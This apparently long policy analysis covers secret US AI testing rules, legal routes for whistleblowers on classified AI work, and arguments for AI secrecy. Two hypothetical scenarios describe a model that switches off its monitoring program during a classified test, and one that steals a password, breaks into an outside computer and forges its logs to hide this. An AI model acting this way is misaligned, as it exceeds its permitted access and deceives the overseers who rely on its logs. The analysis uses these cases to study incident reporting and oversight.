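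The magazine appealed. Before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by an amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and The Progressive published the article that November. No higher court has decided whether the government can censor someone who works out a nuclear secret independently.

A safety report with detailed instructions for an attack would resemble Morland's article more than the Pentagon Papers, so a judge might well agree to block it. The government would find it much harder to suppress a general account of how a model escaped its developer's control. The Progressive case also shows that an order against one publisher does little in practice once someone else has the same knowledge, and AI developers often make similar discoveries at about the same time.

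Export licensing has also faced First Amendment challenges. In the 1990s the government restricted the export of strong encryption software, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his code. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew the ruling so it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Courts have not yet decided whether it also protects model weights, which people can't read the way they read code.

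These cases help people who want to publish. A developer content to stay silent won't challenge a secrecy request in court, and the public generally has no constitutional right to information that a private company holds. The government can also use the state secrets privilege to keep information out of a lawsuit.

### The confidential testing framework

President Trump signed the June order on voluntary testing less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar policy because he worried it might weaken America's technological lead, O'Brien reported for the Associated Press. The order set a 30-day testing window, down from 90 days in an earlier plan. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, taking part may become nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and harm to its reputation. Lutnick's letter, which came ten days after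 the order, made that risk more plausible.

Officials finished the testing framework by its 1 August deadline and went through it with companies at the White House on 4 August. Fortune (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present. According to people who knew about the meetings, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that the framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download.

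Axios reported the day before the meeting that officials also intended the framework to set rules on confidentiality, insider risk and nondisclosure. If a developer accepts these rules in a contract with a federal agency, SB 53's contract clause might excuse it from some of its duties to California. Outsiders could not check whether it had, because the terms are secret.

The companies and the government don't have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September, Altman chose to disclose that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and he called the process "productive".

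TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that the White House argues parts of the process must stay secret because national security tests can contain classified information. This is a reasonable argument for hiding the tests themselves. A rival who knew them could learn which hacking abilities worry American agencies, and a developer who knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it. Hersman (2026) adds in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that a realistic evaluation of biological or nuclear risk depends on intelligence about what hostile groups are trying to do, much of which is already classified.

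The argument for secrecy is much weaker for the rules on who takes part and the programme's legal basis, because these would tell an attacker very little. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. Tim Harper of the centre said the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, a coalition from the left and right made the same request in September. Stan's headline also points to a commercial problem, since the large developers have read rules that their smaller competitors have not. Semafor's columnist was less suspicious and suggested that the government did not yet have a developed system to hide.

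The government can also keep its own safety research from the public without classifying it, by not publishing it. The federal centre that tests AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing some of its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cites two former officials who said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

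On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against the abuse of executive power, used the federal Freedom of Information Act to ask four agencies for the framework's text, participants, terms and legal authority. It wanted a fast answer because, as it argued in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), new models were already going through the secret review. It sued on 1 September. Its central complaint is that the executive branch is deciding which companies can release models, and to which customers, without legislation or oversight (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The order describes the process as voluntary, so the strength of that complaint depends on how much pressure companies face, which the hidden documents might help to show.

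The first records arrived in mid-September. The White House science office released 132 pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost entirely blacked out. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy, refused to release anything more. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's letter and its list of what it held back:

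- the framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security from May, which the government identified as its record on the programme's legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, that name the trusted partners cleared for early access to a model

The government gave different reasons for withholding each. It called the draft order privileged legal and presidential advice. It said the trusted partners' names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes. For the framework, it cited an exemption for classified information, among other reasons, and warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

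That claim seems inconsistent with what officials said in August, which was that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. They may have classified the framework since then, or decided that some passages should have been classified from the start. Executive Order 13526 allows an agency to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only one document at a time and under the direction of a senior official. Bot Mutiny's summary does not explain the change.

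The framework was still secret in early November, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons. A judge can read the seven pages in private and order the release of any part the law doesn't protect. But American courts usually defer to the executive branch on what would harm national security.

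## What protects a whistleblower when the information is classified?

Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer has a security clearance and works on her company's contract with the NSA, adapting a model to find flaws in foreign software. During a classified test, the model switches off the program that monitors it. She tells her managers, and later learns that the agency officials in charge left the episode out of a briefing to Congress.

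An employee who works on classified AI models can lawfully report a concern, but only to a few people. If the company or the agency punishes her for it, she will have fewer ways to challenge the punishment than a colleague who works on commercial models.

### What she has signed

Before she saw any classified material, the engineer signed the government's standard nondisclosure agreement, which binds her for life unless the government releases her. She promised not to give classified information to anyone who isn't authorised to receive it, and to ask an official whenever she is unsure whether something is classified. She also signed over to the government any money she might earn from an unauthorised disclosure.

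A whistleblower who has signed a nondisclosure agreement still has some rights. Since 2012, federal law has required these agreements to state that they do not override the laws on communicating with Congress, protecting whistleblowers, or reporting wrongdoing to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog.

People who work with intelligence sources and methods normally sign a second agreement, which requires them to submit relevant writing to the government for pre-publication review. Frank Snepp, the former CIA officer who lost his book earnings, had skipped this review. The Supreme Court decided his case without oral argument and treated the earnings as money he held in trust for the government, so the government did not have to prove that the book had caused it any loss. In 2021 a federal appeals court rejected five former officials' challenge to the review system. If the engineer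 wanted to publish an essay about careless testing at the NSA, she might have to send it to the NSA first.

Wagner (2026), in *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*, reports that the Trump administration was considering drastically expanding the use of nondisclosure agreements across federal agencies. Democrats from Virginia responded with a bill to strengthen protections for federal whistleblowers.

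### If she goes to a journalist

The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to wilfully give information about national defence to someone not entitled to receive it, if the person disclosing it has reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign country. Each count carries up to ten years in prison. A separate provision covers classified information about codes and ciphers, so it could apply to an engineer who revealed a secret weakness in government encryption.

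The Espionage Act has no exception for disclosures in the public interest, and courts have refused to create one. Samuel Morison, a civilian analyst for the US Navy, sent a British defence magazine satellite photographs of a Soviet shipyard in 1984. He said he wanted the public to understand how fast the Soviet navy was growing. A jury convicted him, and in 1988 an appeals court upheld the conviction, rejecting his argument that the act covered spying but not leaks to the press.

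Daniel Hale's position was closer to the engineer's. He worked for a contractor at an intelligence agency and gave a reporter classified documents about American drone strikes. He pleaded guilty to one count in 2021 and told the judge he had acted out of conscience over the killing of civilians. The judge sentenced him to 45 months in prison.

At trial, the jury would have to decide whether the engineer knew she was breaking the law, and could not acquit her on the ground that the public needed to know. She therefore has no lawful way to take the classified facts to the press, even if every official she approaches ignores her. If she were convicted, the judge could consider her motives when choosing the sentence.

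### The lawful route to Congress

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 created a route for classified complaints, and employees of intelligence contractors can use it. The complaint has to raise an "urgent concern", which means a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity; a false statement to Congress or deliberate withholding of an important fact from it; or retaliation against someone who reported such a concern. Differences of opinion about public policy don't count. The engineer's complaint seems to qualify, particularly if the officials left out the test on purpose.

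She would take these steps:

1. She gives the complaint to an inspector general, either at the agency or for the intelligence agencies as a whole.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, or to the Director of National Intelligence if she went to the inspector general for all the agencies.
3. The agency head or director has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees of the House and Senate, with any comments.
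4. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or passes it on inaccurately, she may contact the committees herself. She must first tell the agency head or director, through the inspector general, what her complaint is and that she intends to contact the committees. She must then obtain and follow instructions on how to do so securely.

If everyone meets the deadlines, the committees receive a credible complaint within 21 days. But the law sets no deadline for the security instructions in the last step, so an official could hold up the complaint by not sending them. The engineer can't ask a court to step in, because the 1998 act bars judicial review of how officials handle the complaint.

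The committees can question the NSA in secret, demand records and cut a programme's budget, so this route can have consequences. But members can't easily tell the public what they learn, and the engineer has no right to make them act.

### How one complaint got stuck

On 12 August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The officer alleged that Trump had used his office to seek foreign help in the 2020 election. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, found the complaint credible and urgent. He sent it to the acting Director of National Intelligence, Joseph Maguire, on 26 August, 14 days after receiving it.

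Maguire did not forward the complaint within seven days. He had consulted the Justice Department, whose lawyers concluded that the complaint did not raise an urgent concern because a president's call with a foreign leader was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority. Nearly 70 inspectors general later signed a letter objecting to this reasoning.

On 9 September Atkinson told the intelligence committees that a complaint existed, without describing it. The House committee's chairman then issued a subpoena, and the press began to report on the dispute. Congress received the complaint on 25 September, 44 days after the officer filed it, and the House committee published a lightly redacted version the next day. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. Trump dismissed Atkinson two months later.

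The complaint reached Congress because the inspector general revealed its existence and members of Congress fought for it. An engineer with a complaint about a software test could expect much less attention from Congress and the press. Congress has since loosened the definition of an urgent concern, so the problem no longer has to fall within the director's authority, but it must still involve an intelligence activity. If the engineer were mainly worried that her company's commercial models behaved in the same way, this route would probably not cover that part of her complaint.

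### Protection for contractors, and the intelligence exception

Two federal statutes protect employees of government contractors, one covering contractors for the Defense Department and NASA and the other covering those for most civilian agencies. According to National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026), an employee may report gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, a breach of law related to a contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The report can go to an inspector general, a member of Congress or a congressional committee, among others. If the company retaliates, the employee has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general and can later sue in federal court, where she can ask for a jury. She can win her job back, lost pay and legal fees.

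This is generous compared with SB 53, since it sets no minimum number of deaths and protects reports to Congress. But these statutes create no new right to disclose classified information, and they exclude the intelligence agencies. They also don't protect an intelligence contractor's employee if her disclosure relates to an intelligence agency's activity, or if she discovered the problem while working for one. Both conditions apply to our engineer. If she had seen the same behaviour in a model that her company was adapting for the Army's logistics staff, she would have had a route to a jury trial.

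In 2014 Congress prohibited intelligence agencies from punishing employees for lawful disclosures to an inspector general, their agency's leadership or the congressional intelligence committees. It extended this protection to contractors' employees in 2018. The law covers reports of dangers to public safety as well as breaches of law, but it leaves enforcement to the president and gives whistleblowers no clear right to sue.

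An inspector general can investigate a whistleblower's complaint of retaliation, and a panel of three inspectors general can review the outcome. They can recommend that the agency remedy any retaliation but can't order it to. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an independent watchdog group, told a House task force that this leaves enforcement to "the agencies that allowed the retaliation to occur in the first place".

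### Losing the clearance

The government can also end the engineer's work without dismissing her, by taking away her clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court made such decisions very hard to challenge. Thomas Egan was a labourer at a base that serviced nuclear submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking, then dismissed him because the job required one. He appealed to the federal board that hears employment disputes. The Court ruled by five votes to three that the board could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether it had been right to deny the clearance.

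Egan was not a whistleblower, but appeals courts have applied the ruling to people who were. They have generally refused to examine whether an agency withdrew a clearance as punishment, since that would mean reviewing the decision itself. A federal appeals court allowed a narrow exception in *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), holding that an employee could sue over colleagues who knowingly reported false information to security officials for discriminatory or retaliatory reasons.

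The Supreme Court said in *Egan* that courts should stay out of security clearance decisions unless Congress specifically provides otherwise. In 2014, Congress banned retaliatory clearance decisions but kept appeals inside the executive branch. The Project On Government Oversight wants Congress to overturn *Egan* by statute.

An engineer at an AI company who loses her clearance is better placed than a career intelligence officer, because she could move to commercial work that doesn't require one. Her options would shrink if more frontier development became classified. A developer that did most of its research under government secrecy rules would have little work for an engineer without a clearance, and it could dismiss her for lacking one, a reason that courts would be reluctant to question.

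### When the evidence is secret

If she does get into court, the government can still claim the state secrets privilege, even in a lawsuit between an employee and a private company. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The head of the department responsible for the information must claim the privilege personally. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security.

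If the judge accepts the secrecy claim, neither side can use the evidence, however important it is. The case may continue on the remaining evidence, but the judge will dismiss it if the engineer can't prove her claim without the secret material, if the company can't defend itself without it, or if a trial would put secrets at risk.

The FBI hired Sibel Edmonds as a contract translator after the attacks of September 2001. She reported poor translations and suspected that a colleague was involved in espionage, and the bureau ended her contract in 2002. When she sued, the government claimed the state secrets privilege. A judge dismissed the case in 2004, and an appeals court agreed the next year. She never got a trial, even though the Justice Department's inspector general, who had access to the secret evidence, found that her allegations were at least a contributing factor in the FBI's decision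 to end her contract.

An AI company could most easily defeat such a lawsuit if its reason for dismissing the engineer depended on classified work. If she could prove her case from unclassified records, such as emails in which managers complained that she had gone to an inspector general, a judge would have more reason to let it continue.

### Information that is restricted but not classified

The law treats classified information differently from information that officials merely want to keep confidential. In 2003 the Transportation Security Administration warned federal air marshals of a possible hijacking plot, then soon moved to cancel their overnight missions from Las Vegas to save money. Robert MacLean, one of the marshals, told a reporter. Members of Congress protested, and the agency reversed the decision. It later dismissed MacLean for revealing "sensitive security information",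 a category defined in its own regulations.

The Whistleblower Protection Act protects federal employees who disclose dangers, even to the press, unless the information is classified or its disclosure is "specifically prohibited by law". In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that an agency regulation did not count as such a "law". In a statement included in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Nonpartisan Whistleblower Advocacy Group Defends Grassley’s Arctic Frost Whistleblowers* (2026), the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower organisation, draws the general lesson that Congress must state any restriction on whistleblowing expressly in a statute.

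The ruling matters for the federal officials who test AI models. If the government gives its testing rules a restrictive label without classifying them, a government scientist who reveals a specific danger to the public may still be protected. That protection ends once officials classify the information.

MacLean's victory does not protect the engineer, because she works for a company rather than the government. If she works on a contract outside intelligence, she has a similar safeguard, because her employer can't use an agreement or policy to take away her rights under the contractor statutes. Most federal contracts also forbid confidentiality agreements that would stop employees from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse to investigators. These rules cover only reports to officials, so they would not protect her if she went to a journalist.

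### How far state law could help

California can't authorise the engineer to share classified information, because federal law prevails over state law. SB 53 protects reports to the state's Attorney General, but unless his staff have the necessary clearance and a need to know, telling them would breach her agreement and could be a federal crime. SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful federal activity, and that exclusion may cover most of what the NSA does with the model.

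State law could be more useful after she has used the federal route. California's general whistleblower law also covers reports of suspected violations to a federal inspector general. If the company dismissed her for that report, she could sue in a California court. Her claim might rest on facts that are not secret: she made a report, her managers found out, and they dismissed her. Federal law does not clearly give intelligence contractors a right to have such a case heard in court.

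The company would have a strong defense if she had lost her clearance, because a state judge would probably decline to review why. It would also be in a strong position if the federal government claimed the state secrets privilege, which applies in state courts too. State law therefore helps most when the company punishes her without any action by the agency.

### A new rule about talking to Congress

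On 20 November 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14438. It requires federal contractors to notify the White House immediately of any congressional request about their communications or work with the executive branch. They must also withhold whatever officials say is covered by executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep some communications confidential. Contractors that disobey could lose their contracts or their eligibility for new ones.

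The order concerns privilege and does not mention classified information or individual employees. National Law Review's analysis concludes that the order can't override the whistleblower statutes, but finds it unclear whether a "congressional request" includes a call from committee staff to a single engineer. The analysis also warns that a company policy of sending all contact with Congress through its lawyers could look like a restriction on employees' own rights, unless the company drafts it carefully.

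The existing statutes forbid a company to retaliate even if an official requests it, unless the request is a mandatory order within the official's legal authority. No court has decided whether an instruction under Executive Order 14438 could count as such an order.

In FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*, Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, called the order "clearly unconstitutional." She noted that whistleblower law would not protect a contractor from losing its contract for complying with a congressional request. Managers who fear that loss may discourage staff from talking to Congress, even where the staff are legally free to do so.

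### The case for closed channels, and the reply

The government's basic argument is that one employee can't judge how much harm a disclosure would do, and a published secret can't be taken back. The engineer knows about her own test, but she may not know that the software flaw she mentions is one the NSA is using against a foreign government, or that a rival could combine her account with other information.

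Presidents have also claimed a constitutional power to control classified information, even when Congress wants it, as President Clinton did when he signed the 1998 act. The recent order on contractors adds the practical argument that officials need to work with companies "without fear that confidential information will be released to unauthorized third parties", and that agencies will otherwise share less. Less sharing could directly affect AI safety, since nuclear officials already give developers only limited guidance from their tests.

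POGO accepts that whistleblower laws should not endanger properly classified information, but argues that Congress could do much more to protect whistleblowers without putting that information at risk, for example by letting independent adjudicators order relief for people who suffer retaliation. It also argues that weak reporting channels make leaks more likely, because people who can't report safely to Congress may turn to the media.

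The evidence for this last claim is hard to interpret. Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents in 2013. He said he had first raised his concerns with colleagues and supervisors. The NSA said it had found only one email, in which he asked a legal question. Congress had not yet protected intelligence contractors' employees from retaliation, so a cautious person in his position would have had good reason to doubt the official route. Nobody can know whether better protection would have changed what he did. But the government's argument for closed channels depends on those channels working, and employees have little reason to trust a channel if they expect to lose their careers for using it.

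### What Congress is considering

The most relevant bill for the engineer is the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act. The Senate passed one version on 29 April 2026 (Bill Sponsor, *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025*, 2025) and a nearly identical one, S. 4631, on 21 May. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) would delete the exceptions for intelligence work from both contractor statutes. It would also protect people who refuse an order to break the law, and let inspectors general propose discipline for officials who ask a company to retaliate. No official would have the authority to ask for retaliation, which would remove the current exception for mandatory orders.

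The House passed its own version on 20 July. FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* notes that this version does not cover intelligence contractors, so the engineer's position would stay roughly the same. On 30 November the House debated the Senate's S. 4631 instead. Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026) reports that the bill won a voice vote, but the member who had introduced the motion objected that too few members were present, and the House postponed the decision. If the House passes the Senate's text without changes, the bill will go to the president with the intelligence exceptions removed.

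The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would make a smaller improvement to how whistleblowers reach Congress. The Director of National Intelligence would have seven days to tell a whistleblower how to contact the committees securely. If the director missed the deadline, the whistleblower could contact the committees without instructions. The same rule would apply at the CIA. The bill also has a section on giving notice of criminal referrals about current or former intelligence employees. This might help overseers notice if an agency responded to a complaint by asking prosecutors to investigate the whistleblower.

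## Would protecting a national AI lead require suspending the disclosure laws?

Several writers have argued that the United States should keep far more of its AI work secret than it does now. They disagree about how much to hide and from whom, but most want above all to hide model weights and training methods. None of the state laws requires a developer to reveal either. The proposals conflict with these laws mainly over the short confidential reports that developers send to state officials.

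### Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, has made the strongest public case for secrecy. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that American companies must keep China from getting their model weights and their "algorithmic secrets", meaning the technical discoveries that make better models possible.

Aschenbrenner thought that stealing the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would do China little good. He feared that China would later steal a model that could do AI research by itself, run many copies of it, and catch up almost at once.

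He considered algorithmic secrets more urgent. He estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by about a factor of three every year, so a few years of secrets could give the same advantage as having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. He estimated that American export controls on chips had perhaps tripled Chinese developers' computing costs.

He also argues that secrecy makes AI safer, because a country with a lead of one or two years could spend an extra six months making sure that a powerful model was under control. With a lead of only a month or two, it would have to race.

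Critics object that tight security slows research. Aschenbrenner replies that a country working at 90% of its normal speed and keeping its results is better off than one working at full speed and losing everything to spies. If only one company accepted the delay, its American competitors would overtake it, so they would all have to accept it. His comparison assumes that spies would otherwise take nearly everything. If they could take only part, a 10% delay would be harder to justify.

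Aschenbrenner's main historical example dates from 1940, when Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite could help sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Early the next year a German physicist measured graphite wrongly and had no published figure to check against. The Germans turned to heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner says doomed their bomb project. Historians disagree about how much the error mattered. Even on his account, Fermi held back a result that would have helped a rival build something. The closest equivalent in AI is a training method, which SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose. A rival would learn much less from a report that a model had escaped its controls.

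To protect these secrets, Aschenbrenner proposes data centres with no connection to outside networks, security clearances and constant monitoring for researchers, and strict limits on who knows what. Researchers would work in secure rooms like those intelligence agencies use. He thinks companies would need the government's help, partly because it can threaten leakers with prison. These measures would restrict employees much more than they would restrict published safety documents. An engineer who knew only her own part of a project would find it harder to judge the dangers of the whole, and could discuss them with fewer people.

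Aschenbrenner does want some oversight. In a later chapter, *IV. The Project*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the government will direct the development of AI much smarter than humans, probably through contracts with existing companies. He notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and says the country probably shouldn't repeat that. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. This would give elected officials some control, but the public would have to rely on them.

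In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak crucial breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has ended, and outsiders can't tell whether he was right. Security seems to have improved. His essay placed Google DeepMind, by its own admission, at the lowest of five security levels. Assessments that Daily Sabah described in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third. By his reading of the scale, that is roughly enough to stop terrorists and criminals, but not North Korea.

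### A case for hiding less

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also calls for protecting weights and research ideas, but mainly from terrorists. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They want security strong enough to stop both well-funded terrorist groups and employees who might release a model because they believe in open access.

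They consider security against a superpower implausible. They say that more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that many others would struggle to get a clearance. Removing these people would send their talent abroad, and closing every other route for spies could take years.

They also think that secrecy between superpowers can be dangerous. In their view, a country that seems close to dominating AI gives its rivals a reason to sabotage its data centres. They call this threat Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival that can't tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial one may attack the wrong target, so they want countries to be able to inspect each other's projects. They suggest that AI systems might one day inspect the projects on site and report only whether each had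 kept to agreed limits.

In domestic policy, Hendrycks and his co-authors want the government to test developers' safeguards, partly because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified. They also want developers to be presumed partly responsible when someone uses a model to cause serious harm. Neither proposal would stop a developer from publishing everything that SB 53 requires.

One of their security proposals could harm whistleblowers. They want the government to share threat information with AI companies, including information about dismissed employees who posed a high security risk. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI's official reason for dismissing him was leaking, and a company could accuse another critic of the same thing. Unless somebody independent checked the claim, the critic might not find work anywhere in the industry.

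### What newer advocates want

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites the danger of espionage and sabotage as a reason for a tightly guarded national project. It warns that data centres built from existing components could contain hidden Chinese devices, and that moving production to the United States would take years. Withholding safety reports would not reduce this danger, because it comes from hardware.

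In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a leader of the SL5 Task Force describes a group of around 40 people from across the industry who are working on stronger defences. They want American AI companies to be able to reach the highest of RAND's five security levels within three years.

Several advocates of a bigger government role also call for more disclosure inside government. Beall (2025), in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, calls for export controls, deterrence, and transparency between government and industry, and would accept nationalisation if necessary. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends that a government-led project report automatically when its computing power passes set thresholds or its tests find worrying abilities. It also recommends formal channels for dissent and stronger whistleblower protection. Richards and Arrington (2026),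 in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, describe advanced AI as a strategic national asset and argue for independent oversight.

The threat from spies is real. In October 2026, prosecutors accused an OpenAI software engineer of hiding a recording device in an office where the company discussed confidential matters, including its work with the government. *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, cited the case as a sign of how far people will go to catch up with the United States. If the accusation is true, a shorter transparency report would not have prevented the spying, because the device recorded conversations inside the office.

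### What a rival could learn from the disclosures

The table compares the seven kinds of information that a government might want to hide with the duties in California and New York.

| Information | Would a rival gain from it? | Does either state require it? | Who would receive it? | Can the developer redact it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, most of the model's ability at once | No | Nobody | Not needed |
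| Training methods | Yes, for every later model | No | Nobody | Not needed |
| Capability test results | Yes from the details, little from a headline result | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk | The public at release; state agencies for internal use | Yes in published documents, no in confidential ones |
| Safety test results | Some, if they show how to get round safeguards | Same summaries | Same | Same |
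| Incident records | Little, unless they describe a working technique | A short report, if the incident meets the legal definition | State agencies; the public sees only anonymised totals | No |
| Security weaknesses | Yes, until the company fixes them | Only a general account of how it protects unreleased weights | The public | Yes |
| Existence of an unreleased model | Some, as proof that a result is possible | Indirectly, through internal-use summaries and incident reports | State agencies | No |

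A developer can therefore obey both laws and still keep its weights and training methods secret. It must explain in its published framework how it guards unreleased weights, but it can cut details that would help a thief.

Companies sometimes publish more than the law requires. On 22 November, OpenAI released figures on the progress of its pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. In an accompanying essay, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous They Can't Control* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as hoping that this openness will help developers agree on limits. A rival could probably learn more about OpenAI's pace from these figures than from a transparency report.

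Rivals could still learn something from incident reports, internal-use summaries and any sign of an unreleased model. These go to state agencies in confidence, and neither state's redaction rule covers them.

### A model evades its controls during defence work

Suppose that in March 2027 a large developer with offices in San Francisco and New York has a contract with the Defense Department. Its staff use an unreleased model to look for flaws in the department's supply software. The department never gets access to the model, so the developer has not deployed it and doesn't have to publish a transparency report.

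On Monday 1 March, an engineer who monitors the model notices a gap in its activity logs. By 9 a.m. on Wednesday 3 March, her team has good reason to believe that the model took a password, entered a computer outside the project and wrote false logs that concealed this. The team becomes certain on Monday 8 March. Nobody is hurt.

The incident can be reportable only as deception by a model, because the other kinds of incident require harm. The deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer makes that judgement first. The developer might argue that the risk came from the lawful activity of the federal government, which SB 53 excludes from catastrophic risk. That argument looks weak, since the contract did not authorise the break-in. But a developer that accepted it would not file a report, so it would have no redactions to explain.

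California may remove some of this doubt. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September Governor Newsom asked for advice on requiring companies to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The recommendations he released on 18 November include wider incident reporting, but the law has not yet changed.

The table assumes that the incident qualifies under the current laws.

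| | Unclassified, no restriction | Unclassified, but the contract restricts release | Classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York deadline | 9 a.m. on 6 March | Same | Same, for facts that are not classified |
| California deadline | 18 or 23 March | Same, unless the contract strictly conflicts | Same, for facts that are not classified |
| What the states receive | The full short report | A report that omits the contract; California might get none | A sentence or two, or nothing |
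| What the company leaves out | Nothing the form asks for | The customer and the task | Every classified fact, perhaps including the date |
| Who reads it | California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's DIGIT, and agencies they share it with | Same, and the defence official who approves the release | The Defense Department; state officials see only the approved part |
| Whom the engineer can tell | Managers, California's Attorney General, federal authorities | Managers; an inspector general or Congress is safest outside the company | Cleared managers with a need to know, and an inspector general |

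**Unclassified work.** New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer has a reasonable belief that an incident has happened, so it falls on a Saturday morning. California allows 15 days from discovery, which gives the developer until 18 March if it discovered the incident on 3 March, or until 23 March if discovery means certainty. The 24-hour rule would apply only if the developer found an imminent risk of death or serious injury, for example because the stolen password opened a system that controlled fuel pumps.

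The short report doesn't have to name the customer or explain how the model got in. IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance, says that New York's regulator must consider passing such reports to the state's attorney general. The public would see at most an anonymised mention in the yearly reports for 2027.

The engineer counts as a covered employee because she manages this kind of risk. If she reasonably believes that the model still poses a catastrophic danger, SB 53 protects her when she tells the state's Attorney General. If the company misses its deadline, California's general whistleblower law also lets her report the violation to the Office of Emergency Services. Neither law would clearly protect her for calling a newspaper.

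**Restricted by contract.** Suppose the contract includes the usual defence clause, which bars the company from releasing unclassified information about the work to outsiders without written approval. Under the standard version, the company must ask at least ten business days before the release. If it asks on 3 March, it can release the information on 17 March at the earliest, one day before California's earlier deadline and 11 days after New York's.

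SB 53 makes an exception only where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. While the department is still considering the request, the company might be able to obey both, so a strict conflict would be hard to show. If the department refused, the company could claim the exception, and California might never learn of the incident. New York has no such exception. There, the company would be safest sending a bare report by 6 March that doesn't mention the contract, then amending it once the department approves. Lawyers could still argue over whether the bare report reveals information about the contract, and a company afraid of losing its customer might decide not to send it.

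The contract could also weaken the engineer's protection. SB 53's exception for federal contracts applies to the whole act, including its whistleblower chapter, so a company could argue that the secrecy clause overrides her right to warn the Attorney General. California's older whistleblower law lacks this exception, but it protects reports of violations, and failing to file an incident report is not a violation if the contract excused it. Federal law would protect her if she reported a substantial and specific danger to the Defense Department's inspector general or to Congress, so she would have good reason to go there first.

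If the work is classified, the company can't describe classified details to state officials who lack clearance, whatever the state laws say. But officials classify particular information, not a whole company. They probably can't classify the model's general tendency to deceive, because the company built the model with its own money. They could classify what the model did during the secret task, including the date and the computer it entered.

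The company would have to ask the department which facts it could release, and neither state law can make the department answer in time. If officials approved only one sentence, saying that a model in internal use had deceived its monitors, the states could do little with it. If they approved nothing, the states might not know that a report was missing.

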